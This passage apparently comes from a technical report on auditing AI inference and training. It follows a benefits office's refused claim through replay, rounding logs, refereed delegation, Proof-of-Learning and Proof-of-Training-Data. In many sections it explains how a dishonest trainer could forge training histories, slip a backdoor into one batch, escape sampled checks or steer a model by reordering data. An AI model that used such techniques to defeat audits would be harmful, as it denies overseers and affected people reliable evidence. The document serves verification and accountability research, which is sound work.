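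Work in 2026 has extended this approach, but it still does not prove that a model wrote a text rather than only read it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares the logits of the served model with those of the full-precision original. Its tests include cases where an 8-billion-weight Llama model is served in place of a 70-billion-weight one. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a customer without a powerful chip check selected layers of a model, adding less than 1 per cent to the provider's work. The paper notes that its commitment checks "do not establish provenance". *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points out that a server could give an answer that no model had computed and commit to an arbitrary set of intermediate values. It leaves full protection against this for language models as an open problem.

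### When the office rents its model

The office itself might be using a substituted model without knowing it. Many organisations rent a model from a provider and see only the text it returns. The provider could save money by running a smaller or quantized model under the same name. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. This doesn't necessarily indicate fraud, since an outdated template could have a similar effect.

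Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that replay requires the weights, the full input and the seed. A customer of a closed model never has all three, so they can't use replay to check which model produced an output. A receipt signed only by the provider doesn't let them check this either. Song instead proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the provider prove facts about its computation without revealing the weights.

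Customers can also run statistical tests without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes one that compares a service's answers with those of the reference weights. The test used about ten answers per question and detected distortions with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. If the weights are secret, the customer can only check whether the service has changed over time. Tests based on text alone also vary in accuracy. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 70B from the original but did little better than guessing on the 8B version. At best, the office can use such tests to learn how its provider usually behaves, but not which model handled claim 4417. A provider that recognises a test can also give it better service.

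### From a matching replay to the claimant's answer

Suppose the auditor replays claim 4417 in September and the result matches the log. The office could still have sent the claimant a different letter, so the auditor has to compare the logged letter with the claimant's countersigned receipt. The auditor must also hash the weights used in the replay and check the result against the digest the office sent out in March. Otherwise the office could train a model in August to give the reason the office wants and present it as the March model.

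A matching replay is good evidence of which model ran only if a cheaper model would probably fail to match. If a cheaper model reaches the same decision as the committed one on 90 per cent of claims, a replay that matches only on the word "refused" is almost no evidence. Matching the full letter and the fingerprints is much better evidence.

Even these can miss a single altered word if the auditor looks only at averages. Suppose the office lets the committed model write the letter but changes the decisive word from "granted" to "refused", which has a margin of 1.90, and lets the model continue from there. Over 200 tokens, this adds less than 0.01 to the average, about half the average margin of the honest run on an A100 chip. The fingerprints also match, because the model did process the altered text. The auditor therefore has to examine the decisive word separately, and the result depends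 on the hardware. In the tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, between one in 100 and one in 1,000 tokens from the honest A100 run had a margin as large as 1.90, so a 200-token letter could easily contain one by chance. On matching H200 chips, fewer than one token in 10,000 did, so the same margin there would be strong evidence of tampering.

The office also must not choose the seed, or it could try different seeds until the model refused the claim. It could instead compute the seed from the claim number and the random number that the claimant's phone signed with her form. Even then, it could rerun the claim after a small change to the system prompt, such as an added comma, so it should commit to the system prompt before any forms arrive.

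If all of this holds, the auditor knows that the committed model, given the logged input and a seed the office could not choose, gives the answer the claimant received. This does not prove that the model ran on 3 March. Song describes a provider that generates an answer with a cheap model and then runs the real model over it. Song accepts this as legitimate if every token complies with the real model's sampling rule. The claimant loses nothing in that case, because she received the answer the real model would have given her.

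A replay that does not match is harder to interpret. The office may have used another model, or it may have lost track of a software version or batch size. An office that wants an excuse for mismatches has a reason to keep poor records, so the tribunal should decide in advance which details the office must log and treat any missing ones as the office's failure.

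## Replaying a weight update to test how a model was trained

A matching letter ties the refusal of claim 4417 to the weights of 3 March, but it does not show how the office produced those weights. The office says it trained the model only on caseworkers' corrections. If it had also trained the model on a few hundred invented refusals, the weights would still match their digest and every letter would replay correctly. An auditor can test the office's account by repeating the training on the corrections from the recorded starting point and comparing the digest of the result with that of the 3 March weights.

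### The update record for 3 March

In the two-weight model, the update on the night of 3 March lowered the income weight from 0.5 to 0.45. The auditor needs more than the corrections to repeat this, because most training programs carry some memory of earlier updates, called the optimiser state. Suppose the office's program keeps a running average of the gradient, a number calculated from the examples that gives the direction and size of the change needed. Each night it makes two calculations:

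new average = 0.5 × old average + 0.5 × tonight's gradient

new weight = old weight − 0.1 × new average

If the old average is 0.2 and tonight's gradient is 0.8, the new average is 0.5 and the weight falls to 0.45. An auditor who doesn't have the old average and starts from zero gets a new average of 0.4 and a weight of 0.46, and would wrongly accuse the office of lying. The update record therefore needs these fields:

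| Field | Content on 3 March |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Digest of 0.8 and 0.5 |
| Starting optimiser state | Digest of the average, 0.2 |
| Ordered data | Root over the corrections and verdicts, in the order the program used them |
| Code and settings | Digest of the training program, its software versions, the step size of 0.1 and all other rules |
| Seed | The starting number for shuffling the data and any other random choices |
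| Resulting weights | Digest of 0.8 and 0.45 |
| Resulting optimiser state | Digest of the new average, 0.5 |

The office can salt these digests and put the whole record under gₜ, the root over the training rules, so that the day's digest E₆₂ covers it.

The settings have to include any rule for skipping steps. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could audit every step. A training step is one change to the weights, calculated from one batch of data. The program skipped 10 of the 80,957 steps because it was set to skip five whenever the gradient grew too large. An auditor who didn't know this rule would apply ten updates that the original run left out.

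As with the daily digests, each night's record must start from the weights that the previous one ended with, but it must now also start from the same optimiser state. If the first checkpoint dates from 1 January, 61 records lead from it to the model that refused claim 4417, and another 184 lead to the model in use on 3 September. The training transcript consists of the records, the data and the checkpoints.

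Even an unbroken chain needs replaying, because the office could record any weights on 3 March and start from them on 4 March.

Keeping the optimiser state for a large model takes a lot of storage. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two numbers for every weight. At four bytes per number, that adds 64 gigabytes to each 16-gigabyte checkpoint of the office's eight-billion-weight language model. The 184 versions would need about 15 terabytes instead of three. The office could avoid this by restarting the optimiser each night, or by keeping every tenth checkpoint and letting the auditor recompute the nights in between.

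### Full replay and random checks

Replaying a whole training run takes at least as much computation as the original. Training OPEN-1B took 27.8 days on 48 chips, so replaying it on one such chip would take more than three and a half years.

An auditor can instead divide the run into segments, such as single nights, and replay a random selection. If a fraction p of the segments is false, n random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

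| False segments | Random checks | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 22 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 2,300 | 90% |

Under the formula, the auditor can draw the same segment twice, which makes little difference in a very long run. If one segment in a run of 1,000 is false, an auditor who never repeats a check needs 900 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If the office falsified one of the 61 nights before 3 March, checking 22 different nights would give a 36 per cent chance of finding it.

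Sampling therefore works well against fraud that has to be widespread to be profitable. A company that charges for 1,000 segments of training and skips 100 of them saves a tenth of its costs, but checking 22 segments will probably expose it. Sampling works badly against someone who wants to change what the model does. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and those points could all go into one night's training.

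The auditor also has to choose the segments after the office has committed to all of them. If the office knew in advance which nights the auditor would check, it could be honest on those nights only. The auditor could select segments fairly by using lottery numbers drawn after the office publishes its log head.

### Finding the first disagreement

If the auditor replays the whole run and gets different weights, the tribunal has two conflicting claims. It cannot itself repeat months of training, but it can find out who is right by rerunning a single segment.

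Suppose the auditor has repeated eight nights of training. The office and the auditor each build a Merkle tree over their own eight checkpoints, C₁ to C₈, and the roots of the two trees differ. A referee then compares digests from the trees, starting at the top.

| Round | Digest compared | Result | First disagreement lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C₁ to C₄ | Same | C₅ to C₈ |
| 2 | C₅ and C₆ | Different | C₅ or C₆ |
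| 3 | C₅ | Same | C₆ |

Both sides agree on C₅, so the referee takes that checkpoint, reruns the sixth night, and compares the result with the two versions of C₆. Neither side can change its claims partway through, because the digests it reveals in each round must hash to the digest it gave before. Each round halves the range, so 1,024 checkpoints take 10 rounds.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adapted this procedure to neural networks from earlier work on blockchains. A trainer that refuses to reveal a digest in time fails the audit. In the paper's description, each leaf of the tree covers only the weights. If the optimiser has memory, the two sides could therefore agree on the weights in C₅ and still disagree about the average to use on the sixth night. The update record closes this gap by also covering the optimiser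 state.

The search saves the referee work, but the auditor must still rerun the whole training to have anything to compare. The method also depends on someone doing this. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) calls the approach optimistic verification, because a result stands unless someone challenges it. The paper notes that the approach needs at least one honest challenger and that such systems often allow several days for challenges. That delay hardly matters in an appeal six months later, but it would be a problem for an office that wants to use the new weights the next morning.

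Honest parties must also get identical results. Rounding can prevent this, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes for an auditor who reruns the work on an ordinary processor. The problem is worse for training than for a single letter, because each update starts from the differences that the previous one left. One harmless difference on the first night would make all eight checkpoints disagree, and the search would stop at a night when nobody had cheated.

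### Copying the trainer's rounding choices

Srivastava and colleagues solved this problem by having both sides calculate with more digits than they need and round after each layer of the network. Rounding removes most differences, because these start in the last digits. It fails when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, so the trainer also records how it rounded.

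Suppose both sides round to two decimal places. The office's chip gets 0.4549, which rounds to 0.45, and the auditor's gets 0.4551, which rounds to 0.46. The office logs "down" for this value. The auditor follows the log and also uses 0.45.

The auditor must not copy every rounding direction. If the office gets 0.4499 and the auditor gets 0.4501, the office rounds up to 0.45 and the auditor rounds down to 0.45. If the auditor copied "up", it would get 0.46 instead. The office therefore logs "ignore" for values that are not near a boundary between two rounded results.

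The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA chip and tested every pairing of trainer and auditor. The weights matched exactly in every pairing with the rounding logs, but rounding without the logs did not prevent them from diverging.

Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed logs for GPT-2 took up 18 to 20 megabytes per step, against the paper's figure of 2.78 gigabytes for storing the weights under an earlier method. That comparison seems generous to the logs, since one copy of 117 million four-byte weights takes up only about 0.47 gigabytes, but the logs for each step are still roughly 25 times smaller than that.

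The logs still take up a lot of storage. Each GPT-2 step processed 512 tokens, so one pass through the 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare would produce about 40 gigabytes of logs. At the same rate per token, the 400 billion tokens used for OPEN-1B would produce about 14 million gigabytes, and a larger model would need more per token. Almost all of this data would go unused, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step on average.

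The logs also give a dishonest trainer some influence over the resulting model. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer that knows which chip the auditor will use and picks the rounding choices that lead to the model it prefers. They argue that the trainer cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every model it can reach comes from the agreed data and settings. That seems right if the auditor copies a choice only when its own value is also close to the rounding boundary. The published correction rule depends only on the direction of rounding, so an auditor should also check how close its value is to the boundary, or at least investigate any step that needs thousands of corrections instead of about 20.

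### Verde and refereed delegation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for rounding logs by making every chip do its additions in the same order. It is designed for refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to two or more providers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. The client can be the referee. The referee accepts the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

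Verde finds the disagreement in two phases. In the first, the referee looks for the training step where the providers diverged. Hashing the weights and optimiser state after every step would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for a model of eight billion weights on the test machine. The providers therefore save, say, 20 checkpoints and send all their digests at once. They then rerun only the segment where the digests first differ, with 20 new checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until they reach a single step. The reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or less than 6 per cent of the original training. With 100 checkpoints per round, the figure falls to about 1 per cent, but a model of eight billion weights then needs several terabytes of storage.

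In the second phase, the referee looks inside that step for the first operation on which the providers disagree. Each provider lists the step's operations in a fixed order, with digests of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee checks each list against the step's digest from the first phase, so a provider cannot invent a new list.

Suppose the office claims that the update on 3 March lowered the income weight to 0.48, and the auditor's replay gives 0.45. Their lists might look like this:

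| Operation | Office | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| New average: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change: 0.1 × new average | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| New weight: 0.5 − change | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The first disagreement is over 0.1 × 0.5, which the referee can settle with one multiplication. In a language model, the disputed operation might multiply two large tables of numbers. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the providers disagree about an operation's inputs, the referee needs no arithmetic and traces the disputed input to an earlier operation or to the starting checkpoint.

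All this relies on RepOps, a library of reproducible operations. When a chip multiplies two tables, it can calculate the entries of the result in any order, or all at once, because they do not affect each other. RepOps fixes only the order of the additions within each entry. This leaves less work to do in parallel, and the cost varies a good deal with the model and the chip:

| Training task | Chip | Extra time compared with PyTorch |
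|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | A100, 80 GB | 126% |

PyTorch is a standard library for training neural networks. The tests used 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, although developers usually train large models using numbers with fewer bits and many chips at once.

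The guarantee assumes that at least one provider is honest. In the claimant's case, the providers are the office and the auditor, so the guarantee protects her against a dishonest office only if the auditor repeats the training. An auditor who copies the office's digests to save money will never disagree with it, and the referee will have nothing to decide. If all the providers lie, the referee accepts one of the false results.

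### Larger models on many chips

When many chips train one model, each calculates a gradient from its share of the data, and the system adds these gradients together. The order of addition also affects the result. Srivastava et al. and Arun et al. both left training across many chips to future work.

OPEN-1B extends RepOps to this case. The seed and the list of data files determine the order of the data, regardless of how many chips take part. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and the system adds the chips' gradients in a fixed order. An auditor with one device can therefore compute the gradients of all 48 chips one after another, add them in the same order, and get exactly the same weights. Gensyn published the data, the code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the audit software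 runs on NVIDIA chips, ordinary processors and Apple computers. Technical problems interrupted the run, which took place in seven parts. After each restart, the team compared the digests of repeated steps with the earlier ones.

The paper reports that its system takes about five times as long as optimised PyTorch, but that figure excludes the time spent computing digests. In the actual run, which computed a digest at every step, the system processed 169,400 tokens a second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch's 1,136,000. The team used 8-bit arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and the model's final prediction error was slightly higher than that of a 16-bit version trained in PyTorch. The digests took about six seconds per step, so faster hashing would reduce the slowdown.

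Gensyn's training run ends in a single hash that fixes its claim about how it trained the model. People still have to replay the steps to test that claim, although Donaghy and colleagues write that the hash "definitively proves" how the model was trained. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 chips, so it would take about 22 minutes on one. Because Gensyn published only every hundredth checkpoint, an auditor checking the step just before the next published checkpoint apparently has to replay the 99 steps before it, which would take about a day and a half on one chip.

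Many volunteers are meant to share this work. The run has about 810 intervals between checkpoints. If each volunteer picked one at random, it would take about 5,900 replays on average to cover them all, whereas assigning each interval to a volunteer would take only about 810. The paper describes the audit procedure but reports no completed outside audits. It also calls RepOps "proprietary", so volunteers may have to rely on software from the company they are auditing.

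*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reduces computation by replaying only about 1 per cent of the steps. It chains update records much like the one for 3 March. At every step, it multiplies the weights by a fixed random table to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those instead of all the weights. On a model of two billion weights split between two chips, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory.

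Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model. They spread that data evenly over the run, which made many steps false. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being replayed, 230 false steps give about a 90 per cent chance of detection. A single false step gives only a 1 per cent chance, so an attacker who could fit all the poisoned examples into one batch would probably escape detection.

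The replays also run on the trainer's machine, where a deliberately obscured program chooses the steps and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or alter this program. A benefits office with full control of its computers would have the time and motive to try, so the tribunal would be safer with an auditor who repeats the steps elsewhere.

### Training on the model's own answers

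OPEN-1B and *Training Witnesses* both deal with pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. The office's nightly update is closer to reinforcement learning, in which the data don't exist until the model produces them. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the scores determine how the weights change.

An auditor can treat the logged answers and verdicts as fixed data and replay only the weight update, using the methods already described. This checks the arithmetic of the update but not where the answers came from. To check their origin, the auditor has to regenerate the answers with the weights that supposedly produced them and rerun the grader on each one. The record must include the version of the weights behind each answer, because training systems often update the current model using answers from a slightly older copy.

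INTELLECT-2 used fingerprints to check the generated answers in a run of this kind. *FSPO* (2026) provides receipts that tie the source code, configuration, execution and evaluation of a reinforcement-learning run to the results the paper reports. Its checklist distinguishes items that a replay "verified" for the method's mechanism from items that the training run only "recorded". The receipts make it harder to swap the configuration afterwards, but the checklist does not include a replay of the weight updates, so an auditor could not use the receipts alone to show that the training produced the final weights.

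### What a match establishes

Suppose the auditor replays all 61 nights before 3 March and every digest matches. The auditor then knows that the recorded procedure, run on the recorded data from the recorded first checkpoint, yields the weights used to refuse claim 4417. The office did not need any undeclared examples to produce those weights. This holds even if the office computed them on other machines or on another date.

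The match does not prove that the data is true. If staff invented 300 corrections in February and logged them as the work of caseworkers, the replay reproduces the effect of those corrections exactly. Somebody could also have constructed the data to produce weights chosen in advance. If the office bought its first checkpoint from another company, the replay starts from that company's model and does not check how that model was trained.

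Discarded runs are missing as well. Donaghy and colleagues report that earlier versions of OPEN-1B's training became unstable, so they changed the design. They disclose this, but the digests of the released run would be the same if they hadn't. The benefits office could train several versions each night with different seeds or data orders and keep the one that refuses the most claims. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the order of the data alters a model far more than changing the chip does, so choosing among versions gives the office more influence than manipulating the rounding logs. The office should therefore take its seed from a public draw held after it has committed to the day's corrections, and use that seed to set the data order.

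With that rule in place, a full match means that whatever made the model refuse the claimant must come from the first checkpoint, the recorded corrections and verdicts, or the training rules. She can ask the tribunal to examine each of them.

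## False training histories that pass the checks

A full match shows that the recorded corrections could have produced the weights of 3 March, but the claimant needs to know whether they did. Suppose the office wanted a stricter model and, one night in February, trained it on three refusals staff had invented. In the two-weight model, the program averages the gradients of the night's examples, and a negative gradient raises the income weight. Staff then searched the files for three genuine corrections with the same average gradient and recorded those instead.

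| | Gradients | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Invented refusals that the office used | −0.9, −0.6, −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Genuine corrections that the office recorded | −0.8, −0.6, −0.4 | −0.6 |

Both lists lead to the same weight, so an auditor who replays the recorded corrections gets a matching digest. Researchers call this kind of substitution forging. It is easy here because the update is a single number. A substitute batch for the office's language model would have to reproduce an update of eight billion numbers, one for each weight. The auditor's method of checking determines whether a forger can get close enough and how much work that takes.

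### Proof-of-Learning and its tolerance

The first widely attacked scheme of this kind dealt with stolen models. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a company to prove that it trained a model that someone else claims. The company keeps a checkpoint every k steps, a list of the examples used at each step, signatures of those examples, and the training settings. A thief has only the final weights and would have to invent the rest of this record. The paper argues that doing so would take at least as much computation as the original training.

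The auditor first checks the starting weights, which must either pass a statistical test for random draws from the declared distribution or come with a training transcript of their own. Without this rule, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. The benefits office would have to meet the same requirement if it had bought its first checkpoint from another company.

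The auditor then reruns some segments of the training. Starting from a checkpoint Wₜ, the auditor repeats k steps to get W′ₜ₊ₖ and accepts the segment if

d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

Here d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and δ is a tolerance for the rounding differences between chips. δ has to be larger than the gap between honest reruns and much smaller than the gap between two models trained separately. To save work, the auditor reruns only the Q largest updates in each epoch (one pass through the data). Jia and colleagues chose the largest because they reasoned that a forger who skips the training has to make large changes to the weights somewhere.

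### Cheaper histories that passed

The check is weak because the tolerance δ is a fixed distance. Suppose δ is 0.01, and a transcript records that one segment moved the income weight from 0.500 to 0.505. The auditor reruns the segment and finds that the recorded examples don't move the weight at all. The segment still passes, because the difference is only 0.005. A forger can therefore make up a series of steps this small from any starting weights to the stolen ones, without doing any training.

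Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, turned this into a working attack. They picked starting weights that passed the statistical test but lay close to the stolen ones, and spaced false checkpoints evenly between the two. They then altered the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them barely changed the weights.

Each forged step costs more than an honest one, so the forgery saves money only if it has few steps. But it also needs enough steps to keep every jump within the tolerance. The table shows which step counts met both conditions.

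| Model and images | Honest training | First version of the attack | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 78,000 steps | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 | 78,000 steps | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 steps | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

The attack also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of the CIFAR-10 images, so comparing the two data sets would not have exposed it. A simpler attack, in which the forger trained normally for a while and then tried to cover the remaining distance with one altered batch, failed, leaving an error about eight times that of an honest rerun on CIFAR-10.

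*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is a response from the scheme's inventors and includes a new attack. They accepted that forgers could beat the scheme but disputed how. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' attack failed when Fang and colleagues cut both values by a factor of ten, which an auditor could have done because the auditor sets them.

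In their own version, the false transcript declares a learning rate (the size of each training step) close to zero, so any data leaves the weights almost unchanged. This works regardless of segment length and without altered images. Making a segment takes no more computation than running the model once, while 100 honest steps take about as much as 300 runs. The forged segments stayed well inside a tolerance of 0.008 even when the auditor reran every one. A person reading the settings might well question a learning rate near zero, but the published check did not examine it.

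A second attack exploited the rule of rerunning only the segments with the largest changes. If the auditor reruns five segments per epoch, the forger really trains five with large steps and invents the rest. In the tests, the auditor always picked the five real ones. This attack would not work against an auditor who draws segments at random after the office has committed to them.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a better tolerance. If g is the change that the transcript claims and g′ is the change that the auditor gets, the segment passes only if

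‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

In the example above, g is 0.005 and g′ is zero, so the permitted difference is zero and the segment fails. With α = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but it still allows the change recorded in a transcript to be almost twice as large as the real one. Fang and colleagues do not claim the rule is the best possible, and they conclude that nobody can yet prove such a scheme secure.

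The exact replay methods of 2024 to 2026 avoid the problem by allowing no difference. A false step from 0.500 to 0.505 has the wrong digest. This defeats all the attacks above in any segment the auditor replays. It doesn't help with the February forgery, because the recorded corrections do lead to the recorded weights.

### Real training that ends at chosen weights

Finding substitute data that leads to a particular set of weights seems very hard for a thief who starts from scratch. Fang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 repeatedly, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The resulting models were about 71 units apart on average, while each was only about 55 units from a model with all its weights at zero. They also tested whether any training image would move a new model towards the stolen weights, and none did. One reason is that a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072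 numbers and an update to ResNet-20 contains about 270,000, so the images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

The benefits office has a much easier task than the thief because it knows the true history and needs to replace only the data between two real checkpoints. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work by Thudi and others on this case, and point out that several sets of data can give the same update. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) cites Kong and others, who forged transcripts for small neural networks to support false claims about the training data. It is less clear how well this works on a model with billions of weights. A near match would satisfy an auditor who allows a tolerance, but it would fail an exact replay if the office had already committed to the original weights.

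Forging also matters for machine unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model. Suppose the claimant asks the office to remove her claim from the training data. If other records could have led to the same weights, the office can produce a history without her claim and argue that there is nothing to remove, and she cannot disprove this from the weights alone. An office that really did retrain the model without her claim also cannot prove it by showing her the new weights. She needs evidence of what went into the training, such as a list of records that the office committed to at the time.

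### Steering a model with genuine data

An office that isn't aiming for exact weights can change the order of the data without changing its contents. Suppose a night's corrections form two batches with gradients of 0.8 and −0.2, which for simplicity do not depend on the current weights. The training program starts with an income weight of 0.5 and a running average of 0.2, as it did on 3 March. A claimant has one year of residence and a monthly income of 1,800.

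| Order of the batches | Running average after each batch | Final income weight | Her score the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then −0.2 | 0.5, then 0.15 | 0.435 | 0.017: granted |
| −0.2, then 0.8 | 0, then 0.4 | 0.46 | −0.028: refused |

Every correction is genuine and both runs replay exactly, yet the office has decided her claim by choosing the order of the corrections. Choi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others in which an attacker reorders existing data to push a model in a chosen direction. Fang and colleagues found that reordering was unlikely to make a new model match one particular set of stolen weights. The two findings are compatible because any of a huge number of stricter models would give an office the extra refusals it wants.

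### Committing before training

A trainer can write a false history more easily once it knows the final weights. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore suggests that a trainer should commit to its data and settings before training starts. The final weights do not exist yet, so the trainer cannot commit to a false history that leads to them.

Shavit's paper, which is about governments checking large training runs, sets a harder standard than Proof-of-Learning. Its Proof-of-Training-Transcript requires the trainer to show that its transcript is the original one, or very close to it. The dishonest party is now the trainer, which knows the true history and might spend more than the original cost of training to hide it, for example by paying double to conceal a run that broke the rules. Shavit leaves finding a method that is both efficient and provably secure as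 an open problem.

The argument for early commitment depends on the training happening after the commitment. Shavit's design establishes this with chips that log the commitment and, later, samples of the weights. The benefits office has ordinary chips, so it could secretly train on invented refusals at 6 p.m., spend two hours looking for genuine corrections with the same effect, and commit to those at 8 p.m.

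The public draw that sets the data order can close this gap without special chips. If the office has to commit at 8 p.m. and the draw is at 9 p.m., the office can't know when it commits which weights its corrections will produce. But this works only if the order affects the result. If the program averages all of the night's corrections into one gradient, as it did with the three invented refusals, the office can calculate the new weight before the draw. The office should therefore have to train in several smaller steps, with the draw determining which corrections go into each.

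Shavit also suggests that auditors keep some of their tests secret, since the trainer has to commit before learning what they are. This may suit an inspectorate, but it would be harder for a tribunal because the office would probably be entitled to see the evidence against it.

### A seed that depends on every record

Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, developed early commitment into a set of practical tests. They call the goal Proof-of-Training-Data, a procedure for convincing an auditor that particular data produced a set of weights. The checkpoints must come from training on the declared data, and the trainer must be unable to find different data that would produce the same weights through honest training.

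For the second condition, they calculate the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ s_rand)

The records are d₁ to dₙ, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the random starting weights, the order of the data, and which records the trainer holds back for testing. Changing a single comma in d₁ changes the seed, and therefore all three.

To design a record that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at the step where the program will use it. But adding the record to the data changes the seed, which changes the order of the data and the weights at every step, so the record no longer has the intended effect.

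The argument falls short of a proof because it depends on treating the hash function as perfectly random and on an informal case that training from a random start rarely ends near a given set of weights. Choi and colleagues also mention that some records might push the weights the same way wherever they appear in the training order, though they knew of no method for making them. An invented refusal has a cruder version of this effect, since it will push almost any model towards refusing. If the office can put enough of them into the declared data, it does not need to control the order.

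The office can also exploit the number s_rand, which Choi and colleagues include so that a trainer can run several experiments on the same data. It gives the office about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Replacing s_rand with the result of the public draw would solve this, but removing it would not, because the office could still get a new seed by adding a space to one correction.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

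For the first condition, Choi and colleagues found a cheap test in the way language models learn. A model predicts text slightly better if it has recently trained on it. The test measures this for a text d and a checkpoint W:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back texts − loss on d

The loss measures prediction error. Suppose the average loss on the held-back texts is 3.2 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.3 to 3.0. M rises from −0.1 to 0.2, which suggests the model trained on d between the two checkpoints. One text is weak evidence, so the auditor tests a sample of texts.

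The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. On average, the model's memory of each segment's data was strongest at the checkpoint right after that segment, then faded. Published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models with a public training order, showed the same pattern. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller.

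The auditor can use this to check the declared order. If a checkpoint did not come from the declared segment, about half of the sampled texts should show a larger rise in M than the median for the whole data set. The chance that 75 or more of 100 would do so is then about three in ten million.

A similar calculation gives an upper estimate of the share of the declared data that the trainer skipped. The auditor sets a cut-off so that, say, 10 per cent of the held-back texts fall below it. Suppose only 1 per cent of the texts fall below it in a segment that the trainer used in full. If the trainer skipped half of the segment, 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% of its texts would fall below the cut-off. Dividing this by 10 per cent gives an estimate of 0.55, slightly above the true share of 0.5.

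Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false history with GPT-2:

| False history | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| The first part of one run joined to the last part of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | No peak in memory for the data of those segments |
| Undeclared data in one segment (50% more web text, or 5% more computer code) | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun of the segment confirmed |
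| 5, 50 or 95% of a segment's data left out | Too many texts with little or no rise in memory |

The memory test cannot find undeclared data, because the auditor does not have those texts to test. A trainer could also hide the large change in the weights by leaving out as much declared data as it secretly adds, but the test for missing data might then reveal the omission.

Without reruns, the new tests on a 1 per cent sample take about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. The auditor calculates four losses for each sampled text, and each calculation takes about a third as much computation as training on that text (4 × 0.01 × ⅓). Rerunning one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add 5.6 per cent, and the full procedure reruns every suspicious segment as well as some chosen at random. The auditor also needs to see the data, the weights and the code, perhaps on computers that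 both sides trust and that have no outside connection.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, so the tests cannot rule out backdoors or show that a trainer avoided a particular copyrighted text. The tests would also miss small direct edits to the weights. Choi and colleagues also note that a trainer might hide a large change by using a lower learning rate than it declared, and that combinations of attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

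### How exposed the nightly update is

The seed formula needs all the data before training starts, so it does not work for online or reinforcement learning. The office's update is a borderline case because the model's answers prompt the corrections, but the day's corrections are complete by evening. Choi and colleagues allow for such cases by using a new seed for each batch of data, as long as each batch is large enough that a forger cannot try every possible order.

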